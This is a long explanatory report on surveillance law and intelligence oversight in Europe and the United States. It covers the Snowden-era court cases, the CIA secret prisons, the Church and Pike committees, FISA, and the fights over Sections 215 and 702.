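Britain had less standing to complain about the NSA, because Snowden's documents showed that GCHQ was copying huge amounts of traffic from undersea cables and sharing it with the Americans. Privacy groups sued, and in February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence agencies, ruled that GCHQ's access to certain NSA data had been unlawful until December 2014 because the public had no way of knowing the safeguards. The tribunal found the arrangement lawful from then on because the government had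 described the safeguards during the case.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave the practices a clearer legal basis. It expressly authorised bulk interception, bulk hacking and the use of large personal databases, and it allowed the government to make internet companies keep records for up to a year of the services their customers connected to. Some of these powers were new, but many covered what the agencies were already doing. In return, a judge now has to approve most of the warrants that a minister signs. Previously a minister could usually authorise interception without a judge's approval.

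In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, a case that began in 2013 and concerned the surveillance law that Britain's 2016 act later replaced. The court accepted bulk interception in principle but found that the old system violated privacy. Nobody independent of the government had authorised the warrants, the applications did not list the kinds of search terms the agencies would use, and no one had to approve in advance a search for a particular person. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. It did not object to the rules on receiving intelligence from foreign agencies.

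Germany and Britain both put surveillance practices into statute, for much the same reason. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both, requires surveillance to rest on published rules clear enough for people to know roughly when it can happen. Before a leak, a practice without such rules can survive because almost nobody can show that it affects them. Afterwards people sue, and a government that wants to keep the practice has to ask parliament for a statute. Legislators tend to demand more oversight in exchange, but the statute makes the agencies' powers much harder to challenge.

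### A complaint about Facebook

In June 2013, Maximilian Schrems complained to the Irish data protection regulator about Facebook, which sent its European users' data from its Irish subsidiary to the United States. European law generally allows such transfers only if the receiving country protects the data adequately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had decided in 2000 that American companies met this standard if they joined a voluntary scheme called Safe Harbour. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because of that decision.

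Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the EU's highest court. *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015) explains why the judges struck down Safe Harbour. The scheme bound companies but not the American government, whose national-security demands overrode it. Europeans also could not go to court to see their data or have it erased. Schrems had based his complaint on Snowden's disclosures, and the judges found support for their reasoning in two Commission papers from November 2013, in which the Commission concluded that American authorities could use European data beyond what national security strictly required. The Commission then kept Safe Harbour in force for almost two more years while it negotiated.

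The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to July 2020 and gave Europeans an American ombudsperson to receive their complaints. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250 on the adequacy* (2020), the surveillance programs still went beyond what was strictly necessary. It also says the ombudsperson was not clearly independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. More than 5,000 American companies had relied on the agreement, according to the ACLU's *Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement* (2020).

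The judges left companies one alternative, a set of standard contract terms for protecting the data. But a contract between two companies doesn't bind the NSA. Companies sending data therefore had to check whether American law let the recipient follow the terms, and stop the transfers if it did not. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers it had made under such terms.

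Diplomats had been negotiating over Safe Harbour since 2013, but they also had to protect trade and intelligence cooperation. The judges had to decide only whether the Commission had followed EU law. Schrems didn't have to prove that the NSA had looked at his data, a requirement that has defeated many lawsuits in American courts. A European court cannot give orders to the NSA, but it can stop a company from sending data to a place where the NSA can get it, which made American surveillance a problem for American business. A secret AI project that relied on a company with many European customers might be vulnerable to a similar lawsuit.

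American officials can fairly complain that in these cases the court examined American spying more closely than it could examine much of what European agencies did, because EU treaties leave national security mainly to the member states.

### The third agreement

In October 2022 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that limited the purposes of electronic spying and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Commission approved the new Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. The lawsuits had led to a court that could give American intelligence agencies binding orders, while Germany's request for a no-spy agreement had produced nothing comparable. They did not end the collection of foreigners' communications under Section 702.

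Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, sued as an ordinary user of online services to annul the new framework. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) explains that the General Court considered the review court independent enough, partly because the attorney general could dismiss its judges only for good reason. The General Court also held that bulk collection needs no advance approval from a judge if a court can review it afterwards. Critics replied that a president could revoke the whole arrangement overnight. According to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*, the ruling concerned the position when the Commission approved the framework, so it did not settle whether the safeguards are still adequate. *Third Time's the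 Charm?* (Satish, 2026) notes that in January 2025 the White House had removed three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps to supervise the framework.

Latombe appealed on four grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe against the judgment* (2025). He disputes the independence of the review court's judges and argues that a tribunal needs a proper basis in law, not just an executive act. He also argues, citing *Big Brother Watch*, that someone independent should approve bulk collection in advance. Finally, he objects to the president's power to add purposes for bulk collection in secret.

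In June 2026 the US Supreme Court gave the framework's opponents another argument when it ruled that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework. Europe's data protection regulators asked the European Commission to review the agreement, and Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge. On 19 November, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that officials on both sides were still confident, that more than 3,700 organisations had joined, and that Latombe's appeal was undecided. A European Commission official said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That may be right, but European officials also defended the two earlier agreements.

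### The secret prisons

In November 2005, *The Washington Post* reported on the CIA's prisons without naming the Eastern European countries that hosted some of them. European governments asked the United States for an explanation. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice replied that the United States respected its partners' sovereignty and that shared intelligence had saved European lives, hinting fairly plainly that some of the governments asking already knew about the prisons.

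After the article appeared, at least one host country gave the CIA only hours to close its site, according to a US Senate report released in 2014. The report omits the country's name, but outside researchers have identified it as Romania. The demand, which was not public at the time, probably disrupted the program more than the public protests did.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, appointed Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, to investigate. He had no power to compel witnesses, so he relied on flight records and confidential interviews. In 2006 he described how European states had helped with secret detentions and transfers, and in 2007 he concluded that Poland and Romania had hosted prisons, which both governments denied.

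The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland in July 2014 in cases brought by two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The judges counted Poland's refusal to hand over documents against it and found that it had known what the CIA was doing and had helped. They awarded each man €100,000. Similar judgments against Romania and Lithuania followed in 2018. The United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so it paid nothing, and no official in the three countries is known to have gone to prison over the CIA sites.

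Italy prosecuted Americans for a CIA abduction. In February 2003 CIA officers and their Italian helpers seized an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar from a street in Milan, and he was later tortured in Egypt. Investigators identified the team largely through its mobile-phone records, so the case began with police work rather than a leak. In 2009 a Milan court convicted 22 CIA employees and an Air Force colonel in their absence, and Italian courts later convicted three more Americans.

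None of the convicted Americans has served a prison sentence in Italy. Successive governments declined to press for extradition, and two presidents granted pardons or shortened sentences. The government also used state secrecy to protect its own intelligence officers, and an appeals court overturned their convictions. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had let those responsible escape punishment. The convictions still made travel risky for the Americans. Portuguese police detained one former CIA officer, Sabrina de Sousa, in 2015, and she was close to being sent to Italy when she received a partial pardon in 2017.

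### Were the allies only pretending to be angry?

Sceptics say that allied leaders only act shocked for their voters, since they spy too and need American intelligence. Bernard Kouchner, a former French foreign minister, more or less admitted this in October 2013 when he said that France also eavesdropped but was jealous of the Americans' greater means. Germany's quick return to sharing data fits this view, as does Italy's reluctance to pursue extradition.

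The court cases are harder to explain this way. Judges in Luxembourg, Strasbourg, Karlsruhe and Milan ruled against the wishes of their own governments or the Commission, and those governments then had to pay compensation or rewrite laws. But the courts were slow. Safe Harbour lasted more than two years after the first Snowden story, and the Polish judgments came almost nine years after the *Post*'s article.

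The costs also fell mostly on companies and European governments, even if the aim was to change how American agencies behave. Meta paid the €1.2 billion fine, and Poland, Romania and Lithuania compensated the CIA's prisoners. In 2013 an American think tank predicted that the NSA leaks could cost US cloud-computing companies up to $35 billion over three years. Some customers left, including the German government, which ended a contract with Verizon, but American companies still hold most of the European cloud market.

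The protests may still have helped the courts. A politician who has complained loudly about a secret program can't easily refuse to investigate it, and investigations produce written records. Judges in Strasbourg drew on Marty's reports in the prison cases, and judges in Luxembourg similarly used the Commission's papers in ruling against Safe Harbour.

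## How did the 1974 story about CIA domestic spying lead to new law?

After Seymour Hersh's story about CIA domestic spying appeared in *The New York Times* on 22 December 1974, two committees of the US Congress investigated the agency. They had the power to subpoena witnesses, which Dick Marty lacked when he investigated the CIA's European prisons thirty years later. By the end of 1978, the United States had permanent intelligence committees and a law on national-security wiretaps. The story led to these changes partly because the CIA had already compiled much of the evidence against itself.

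### The list inside the CIA

Besides the files on antiwar activists, *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces* (Hersh, 1974) mentioned an internal check that had found dozens of other illegal acts going back to the 1950s. These included break-ins, wiretaps and the secret opening of mail.

James Schlesinger had ordered that check in May 1973, a few months after he became CIA director. He had just learned that the agency had helped two of the Watergate burglars, both former CIA officers, with "dirty tricks" for President Nixon. Blanton (2007), in *The CIA's Family Jewels*, writes that Schlesinger told employees to report anything, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Their replies filled 693 pages, which insiders called the "Family Jewels".

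Schlesinger stopped the questionable operations at home, and his successor, William Colby, told the chairmen of the two congressional subcommittees on the CIA about the problem. Neither opened a public inquiry. One of them, Senator John Stennis, had once cut Schlesinger off when he tried to describe a coming operation. "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know," Stennis said, according to *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history page. Colby did not brief the Justice Department until 31 December 1974, after the story had appeared, and he briefed President Ford three days later. So for about nineteen months the CIA's record of its own misconduct had almost no effect outside the agency.

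Colby replied to Ford in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to President Ford*, admitting "certain errors" but denying that the domestic spying had been "massive". Hersh had reported at least 10,000 files on Americans. Colby's own list for the Justice Department gave more than 9,900, and Senate investigators later counted about 7,200, along with a computer index of some 300,000 names. Hersh's figure may have been a little high, but "massive" seems fair.

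The story's timing also made a congressional response more likely. Nixon had resigned in August, and voters had elected about 75 new Democrats to the House of Representatives in November. Days before the story appeared, Congress had passed the Hughes–Ryan amendment, which required the president to approve the CIA's covert operations abroad and report them to Congress. By contrast, after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed newspapers evidence that the bureau was spying on dissidents, Congress did not open a comparable inquiry into the FBI until 1975.

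### Ford tries to contain the matter

In early January 1975 Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2015), in *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses*, describe it as an inquiry by people the White House trusted to avoid sensitive subjects. Ford undermined this plan when he told visiting newspaper editors that he wanted to keep the investigation away from matters such as the CIA's part in assassination plots. The press soon began reporting on the plots.

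The Rockefeller Commission voted, against Rockefeller's wishes, to investigate CIA assassination plots, but the White House removed all 86 pages that the staff wrote about them. The National Security Archive's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report* (2016) shows that Richard Cheney, then a deputy to Ford's chief of staff, supervised other edits as well. The commissioners had wanted CIA employees to be able to go to the director or the inspector general if they doubted that a White House request was proper. The edited version mentioned only the director and covered only requests that arrived outside an approved channel.

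The Rockefeller Commission called some of the CIA's activities "plainly unlawful" in its June 1975 report. After the press kept asking about the commission's files on assassination plots, Ford gave them to the Senate. That gave the Senate's investigators a head start on the subject he had most wanted to avoid.

### How the Church Committee got its evidence

The Senate voted 82–4 on 27 January 1975 to create a committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, led the committee, and John Tower, a Texas Republican, was his deputy. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists six Democrats and five Republicans as members, a narrow margin for a Senate with a large Democratic majority. The party leaders chose the members for political balance and experience.

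Church and Tower met Ford on 5 March. Ford promised to cooperate but would not put the promise in writing, because the House would then want the same terms. In practice, Cheney decided which records the committee could have. Investigators could read some files only at the agency that owned them, an arrangement known as "fondling files", and received short abstracts of others. But they had some leverage, because the CIA's own lawyer had advised that Congress could release secrets without legal consequences.

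According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the staff nevertheless had unprecedented access, and used the Family Jewels and similar reports at other agencies as guides to what to request. Access could be both obstructed and unprecedented because Congress had asked for so little before. The staff, which peaked at 150, interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents in about 15 months.

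The committee held most of its hearings in private to protect intelligence methods. In the autumn of 1975 it televised a few on subjects it had picked in advance, such as the FBI's campaign against the civil rights movement. These precautions made it harder for officials to argue that the senators were careless with secrets.

### What the committee found

The Church Committee's final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), covered far more than Hersh's story. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. For nearly thirty years, three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the United States. This program, which the NSA called SHAMROCK, ended only in May 1975, while the committee was at work.

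Besides collecting information, FBI agents working under a set of programs called COINTELPRO tried to break up marriages with anonymous letters, get people fired and provoke rival groups into quarrels that might end in killings. They also sent recordings from hidden microphones to Martin Luther King Jr., with an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself.

Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon had received political intelligence from the agencies. Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check its files on the staff of his 1964 opponent, and Robert Kennedy, as attorney general, received the results of a wiretap on King. Republicans could therefore support the findings without singling out Nixon again, and Democrats could not blame everything on him. In an August 1975 television interview quoted in the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021),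 Church warned that the government's surveillance technology could "make tyranny total in America" unless the agencies stayed within the law.

The Church Committee's most contentious report was a separate one on assassinations. It found that American officials had initiated plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. Horrock reported in *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots* that officials also became involved in plots that led to the deaths of three other foreign figures, but that there was no evidence that a plot begun in Washington had killed anyone.

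On 31 October Ford asked Church to keep the report secret. Ford's advisers had warned of an "appalling and shattering impact" abroad, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025). Church replied that people had to know about their government's mistakes to correct them. The full Senate debated the report in a closed session on 20 November and took no vote, so the committee released it that day. The release caused the United States some embarrassment, but it seems not to have done harm on the scale the advisers predicted.

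### How the House inquiry lost its support

The first chairman of the House investigation, Lucien Nedzi, was the other legislator whom Colby had told about the Family Jewels in 1973. When *The New York Times* reported this in June 1975, his fellow Democrats rebelled and he resigned. In July the House replaced the committee with a new one under Otis Pike of New York.

Haines (1998), the CIA's official historian, tells the story from the agency's side in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*. Pike would not accept the CIA's conditions for handling documents and insisted that his committee could declassify them on its own. In September the committee released an intelligence summary that included the words "and greater communications security" in a passage about Egyptian preparations for the 1973 war with Israel. Officials said the phrase revealed that the United States could monitor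 Egyptian communications. Ford cut off the committee's access to secrets, even though Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had apparently given similar information to two journalists for a book. Ford restored it after Pike agreed that the president would settle future disputes over what to publish.

Pike later argued that this agreement didn't cover his final report, and the committee voted to release it in January 1976. Much of the text was already reaching the press. On 29 January the House voted 246–124 to block publication until Ford approved the contents. Pike complained, "The House just voted not to release a document it had not read." The television reporter Daniel Schorr gave a copy to *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly, which printed it in February. According to MuckRock's *Thanks to the CIA, you can read the report*, Kissinger called the leaks "a new version of McCarthyism".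 The House investigated but never identified Schorr's source. The New York Review of Books argued at the time that many of the leaks had come from the executive branch and the intelligence agencies.

The fight drew attention away from some sensible work by Pike's committee, which examined how much intelligence cost and how well it predicted wars. Church had largely left those questions alone. Pike's committee concluded that the CIA had been "utterly responsive" to presidents and their advisers, whereas Church had compared the agency to a rogue elephant. Pike's conclusion was probably closer to the truth, and it was more awkward for the White House.

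The murder of a CIA officer also turned opinion against the investigations. On 23 December 1975 gunmen shot Richard Welch, the agency's station chief in Greece, outside his home in Athens. The magazine *CounterSpy* had earlier named him as a CIA officer, and an Athens newspaper had published his name and address in November. Neither congressional committee had exposed him, but critics used his death to argue that disclosures got people killed, and the House voted on Pike's report five weeks later. The killing also helped bring about the 1982 law against naming covert officers, under which John Kiriakou went to prison three decades later.

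### New committees and executive rules

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976 by a vote of 72–22. The House followed in July 1977 by a much narrower vote of 227–171. The new committees had budget authority and professional staff, so oversight no longer depended on a few senior legislators who preferred not to know what the agencies were doing.

In other areas, President Ford acted before Congress did. In February 1976 he issued Executive Order 11905, which restricted the CIA's collection of information about Americans and banned "political assassination". Senator Church wanted the ban in a statute that defined the term, because a later president could undo an executive order. Congress never passed one. President Carter widened the ban slightly, and every president since has kept it.

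In March 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI's investigations of domestic political groups. Agents could open a full investigation only if they had specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. A preliminary inquiry normally had to end within 90 days, and the Justice Department reviewed full investigations at least once a year. The number of open domestic-security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to 626 by September 1976, but most of the decline came before the guidelines took effect, as the Vietnam War ended and the bureau came under scrutiny.

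Levi's rules also reduced the pressure for a law. Senators spent several years drafting charters that would have defined the powers of the FBI and the intelligence agencies in detail, but none passed. Most of the Church Committee's recommendations that took effect did so through rules the executive branch wrote for itself.

### Why officials wanted a wiretap law

Hersh wrote little about wiretaps in his story, and a bombing case in Michigan contributed at least as much to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In 1971 the government was prosecuting three members of the White Panthers, a radical group, including one for bombing a CIA recruiting office. Agents had overheard him on a wiretap that the attorney general had approved without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to give the defence its records of the conversations, and the government appealed.

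The Supreme Court ruled against the government on 19 June 1972 in *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called the *Keith* case. All eight justices who took part agreed with the result. Lewis Powell, whom Nixon had appointed, wrote that the Fourth Amendment requires a judge's approval before the government wiretaps a domestic group in the name of national security. He reasoned that officials responsible for investigating threats should not be the only judges of how far they may go. The Justice Department dropped the charges rather than hand over the records.

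Powell expressly left open whether the president needed a warrant to wiretap foreign powers or their agents. An American antiwar group with foreign contacts might count as either a domestic group or a foreign agent, and the lower courts soon disagreed about how to tell the two apart. If an official guessed wrong, a prosecution could collapse, as the Michigan one had, and the people overheard could sue. Telephone companies that helped with the wiretap faced lawsuits too.

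Powell had also suggested that Congress could set looser standards for security wiretaps than for criminal ones, and could send the applications to a specially designated court. Levi took up the idea, and Ford proposed a bill in March 1976. Carter's attorney general, Griffin Bell, supported a revised version, which the Senate passed 95–1 in April 1978. When Carter signed the act that October, he said it would remove doubts about the legality of such surveillance and assure FBI agents that a statute authorised their work. The public had learned from the inquiries why wiretapping needed limits, but the Senate vote was so lopsided partly because the executive branch also stood to gain from the law.

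### How the government gets a FISA order

If the FBI wants to tap the phone of an American in Washington whom it suspects of spying for Russia, an agent must swear to an application that identifies the target and the phone and gives the facts behind the suspicion. A senior national-security official, often the FBI's director, must certify that a significant purpose of the tap is to obtain foreign intelligence and that ordinary methods could not reasonably obtain it. The application must also include "minimization procedures", which limit what the FBI may keep and share about Americans. The attorney general or one of a few senior deputies must approve the application.

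The application goes to one of 11 federal judges, originally seven, whom the chief justice selects for the FISA court. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using that phone. An American generally counts as an agent only if he or she is knowingly involved in spying, sabotage or terrorism that breaks or may break criminal law. Activities protected by the First Amendment, such as speeches and protests, cannot be the only basis for the finding. The judge reviews the official's certification much less closely and can reject it only if it is clearly wrong.

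An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask for renewals. In an emergency the attorney general can approve a tap immediately and apply to the court within seven days. If a judge refuses an application, the government can appeal to a special court of review.

To approve a criminal wiretap, a judge needs probable cause to believe that someone is committing a particular crime, and the target usually receives notice after the tap ends. The target of a FISA tap usually never finds out. Prosecutors who want to use FISA recordings at trial must tell the defendant, but the judge can review the wiretap application without showing it to the defence.

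FISA made itself and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance in the United States, and it made unauthorised wiretapping a crime. But Congress defined electronic surveillance narrowly. The act did not cover the NSA's collection abroad, and it left out most international calls that travelled by satellite unless the agency was deliberately targeting a particular American in the United States.

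### What has lasted

FISA and the two intelligence committees have been in use for nearly half a century. The Senate committee spent years on a report of more than 6,000 pages about the CIA's secret prisons, and in 2014 it published a long summary over the agency's objections. CIA employees had meanwhile searched computers the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director had to apologise. The committees have been weaker at telling the public about programs they accept. For example, they knew about the bulk collection of phone records for years before Snowden revealed it.

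Attorney General William French Smith replaced the Levi guidelines with looser ones in 1983, after only seven years. In 2002, John Ashcroft let agents attend public events without suspecting a crime. Since 2008, the FBI has been able to open an "assessment" of a person or group without specific facts pointing to wrongdoing. Attorneys general could make these changes without asking Congress.

The ban on assassination is still formally in force, but successive administrations have interpreted it as not covering the killing of terrorists or enemy fighters. In November 2025, when the Trump administration was threatening Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an analyst at the National Security Archive warned that the government seemed ready to abandon the ban. American forces captured Maduro alive in January 2026.

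Critics of FISA argue that it did more to legitimise surveillance than to limit it. From 1979 to 2012 the FISA court received nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. Only the government's lawyers normally appear before it, so a judge may not notice if the FBI leaves out something that helps the target. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the supporting files for 25 applications and found apparent errors in all of them, though the department later said none had made an order invalid. Some conservatives, including former solicitor general Robert Bork, had opposed the bill in 1978 partly because they expected a judge's signature to protect officials. They thought an attorney general who had to answer personally for a wiretap would be more careful.

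The approval rate is weaker evidence against the court than it seems. Government lawyers can withdraw or rewrite an application when a judge objects, and the court reported that about a quarter of the matters it handled in the summer of 2013 changed substantially because of its questions. Other applications presumably never get past the attorney general. Robert Kennedy approved the wiretap on King without going to a judge, but under FISA someone would have had to swear that King was a foreign agent and convince a judge of it. The critics have a better case on bulk collection, because Congress wrote FISA mainly with taps on particular people in mind and left most of the NSA's work abroad to the president.

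## What did the 2005 and 2013 disclosures change in surveillance law?

The program that *The New York Times* exposed in December 2005 bypassed both FISA and the criminal wiretap law. Congress responded by rewriting the law so that much of the program could continue legally. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Congress ended one program, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and left most of the others running.

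### How Congress legalised the wiretapping

In January 2006 the Justice Department published a legal defence of the program. FISA made it a crime to wiretap "except as authorized by statute". The department argued that Congress had passed such a statute three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it authorised military force against those responsible. It reasoned that authorising force included authorising wiretaps, because armies have always intercepted enemy communications. If that argument failed, the department said, the president's power as commander in chief overrode FISA.

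The first argument, that Congress had already authorized the wiretaps, had an obvious weakness. FISA already dealt with war, and allowed wiretaps without a court order for only the first fifteen days after Congress declared war. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales had also told reporters that the administration had discussed amending FISA with some members of Congress, who advised that it would be difficult, if not impossible. If those members expected Congress to refuse this power, it is hard to believe that Congress had already granted it.

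The courts never settled whether the program was legal. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that it was not, but an appeals court threw the case out because the journalists, lawyers and scholars who had sued could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, learned it was a target when the Treasury accidentally sent its lawyers a Top Secret document. It won before a trial judge in 2010 but lost on appeal in 2012 because Congress had not allowed that kind of damages claim against the government.

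The telephone companies faced greater legal risk, with about forty lawsuits accusing them of helping the NSA without court orders. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a locked room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the agency. In July 2006 a judge ruled that the state secrets privilege did not require dismissing the main case against AT&T.

Meanwhile the administration was trying to bring the program under the FISA court. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) reports that in January 2007 the court let the government decide which people had probable links to al-Qaeda. When the government sought a renewal in May, the court insisted on deciding each case itself. Officials complained that this required too many staff and left an "intelligence gap".

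Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007 as a 180-day stopgap. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve surveillance of people they reasonably believed to be abroad, for up to a year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed only the procedures for keeping out purely domestic messages, and had to accept them unless the government was clearly wrong. The act expired in February 2008, while the House was resisting immunity for the phone companies.

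The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 made the arrangement more durable and created Section 702. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification each year that sets out how the agencies will choose foreign targets, limit what they keep about Americans and search the results. If the court approves it, the government can order companies to hand over the targets' communications without a judge considering each target.

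Section 702 also covers more people than the program it replaced. Officials had described the original wiretapping as limited to people linked to al-Qaeda, but Section 702 allows surveillance of any foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. In exchange, the government now needed a court order to target an American overseas, which had previously required only the attorney general's approval.

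The same act protected the phone companies from lawsuits. A judge had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president, even if the assurance was wrong. The trial judge dismissed the cases in 2009, so the people who had sued never learned whether the companies had broken the law.

In February 2013, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against lawyers and journalists who had challenged Section 702, holding that the challengers could only speculate that the NSA was collecting their communications. Snowden's first documents appeared a little over three months later.

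### How Section 215 came to cover nearly every call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for "any tangible things", such as business records, if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised terrorism or spying investigation. The NSA had been collecting phone records since 2001 on the president's authority alone. According to an NSA inspector general's draft report that Snowden leaked, one company became nervous after the *Times* story and wanted a legal order compelling it to help. The court approved the first bulk order for phone records under Section 215 in May 2006.

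The government argued that every record was relevant because some were of terrorists' calls, and analysts could find those only by searching the whole collection. The court accepted this argument but did not issue an opinion explaining why until August 2013, more than seven years after its first order.

The NSA kept the call records for five years. If the agency reasonably suspected that a phone number was linked to terrorism, an analyst could look up the number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. The agency used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but the oversight board calculated that a single search would cover more than 420,000 numbers if each person had 75 new contacts. In February 2014 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was collecting less than 30 percent of Americans' call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

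### Forty-six recommendations and a deadline

Obama's Review Group published 46 recommendations in December 2013. Its members wanted phone companies or another private body to keep the records, a public advocate to argue before the FISA court, and a warrant before agencies searched Section 702 data for Americans' messages. They also recommended more protection for foreigners and an end to any effort to weaken encryption standards.

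Obama adopted some of this himself in January 2014. He required court approval for phone-record searches except in emergencies, and limited them to two steps from the starting number. His Presidential Policy Directive 28 allowed bulk collection to continue, but restricted the use of communications collected that way to six purposes, such as countering espionage and terrorism. It also applied some of the limits on how long agencies could keep Americans' data to foreigners' data.

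Six days after Obama's speech, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the phone program. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the statute allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them. In July the board unanimously found the core of Section 702 lawful, though it thought searches for Americans' communications came close to being unreasonable under the Constitution.

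On 7 May 2015, an appeals court in New York agreed with the board's majority about Section 215 in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The American Civil Liberties Union could prove that the NSA had its records because Snowden had leaked an order to a Verizon subsidiary, and the group was a customer of that subsidiary. The judges held that records of everyone's calls could not all count as "relevant", but they did not order an immediate halt to the collection because Congress was already debating the law.

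Congress was debating the Section 215 program largely because of a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A reform bill had died in the Senate in November 2014, but Section 215 was due to expire at the beginning of June 2015, so opponents of reform could no longer keep the program by doing nothing. The authority lapsed briefly, and on 2 June the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 votes to 32.

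The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the government to name a "specific selection term" when it seeks records, such as a person or a phone number, but not a city or an entire phone company. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get a court order for those within two steps of a suspect's number. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records ended on 29 November 2015.

Officials must also review significant FISA court opinions for release and publish as much as possible, or at least a summary. The court must keep a list of at least five outside experts and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. These experts have less power than the permanent advocate the Review Group wanted, because the court decides when to hear them. Still, after one expert warned that Americans' identities could be exposed, the court limited what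 the NSA could share when it vetted foreign travellers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

### The replacement fails

The NSA stopped using the new phone-records program early in 2019. In 2017 it had received more than 534 million records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the program since 2015, because companies had sent records it had no right to receive and it could not reliably separate them from the rest.

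The oversight board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice. That record helps explain why the NSA gave up the program so readily.

Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, after a short extension. The House and Senate had passed different renewal bills, and President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto. The law returned to its narrower pre-2001 form, which covers records from businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms. But the expired version still applies to investigations that began before it expired. Wyden (2026) complained in a press release that the government had used this loophole to more than quadruple its collection under the expired powers.

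### Section 702 and the tied vote

In January 2018, Congress renewed Section 702 for six years and began requiring the FBI to get a court order to read Americans' messages in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. By the end of 2022, the FBI had not obtained any such orders.

By then, the dispute was mainly about searches. When a foreign target writes to an American, both sides of the exchange go into the database, and an FBI agent can search it for the American's name. A court opinion released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including one batch covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Critics drew much of their evidence from court opinions released under the 2015 publication rule.

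*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the FBI needs no warrant to read what the government already lawfully holds, just as it needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities. The comparison is rather poor, because citizens knowingly give the government their tax returns. The FISA court has repeatedly agreed that searching lawfully held data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, but other federal judges have been less sure. In a decision released in January 2025, a judge in Brooklyn found that such searches of one man's messages had violated the Constitution.

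On 12 April 2024 an amendment that would have required a warrant, with some exceptions, failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voted for it, and 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats voted against it.

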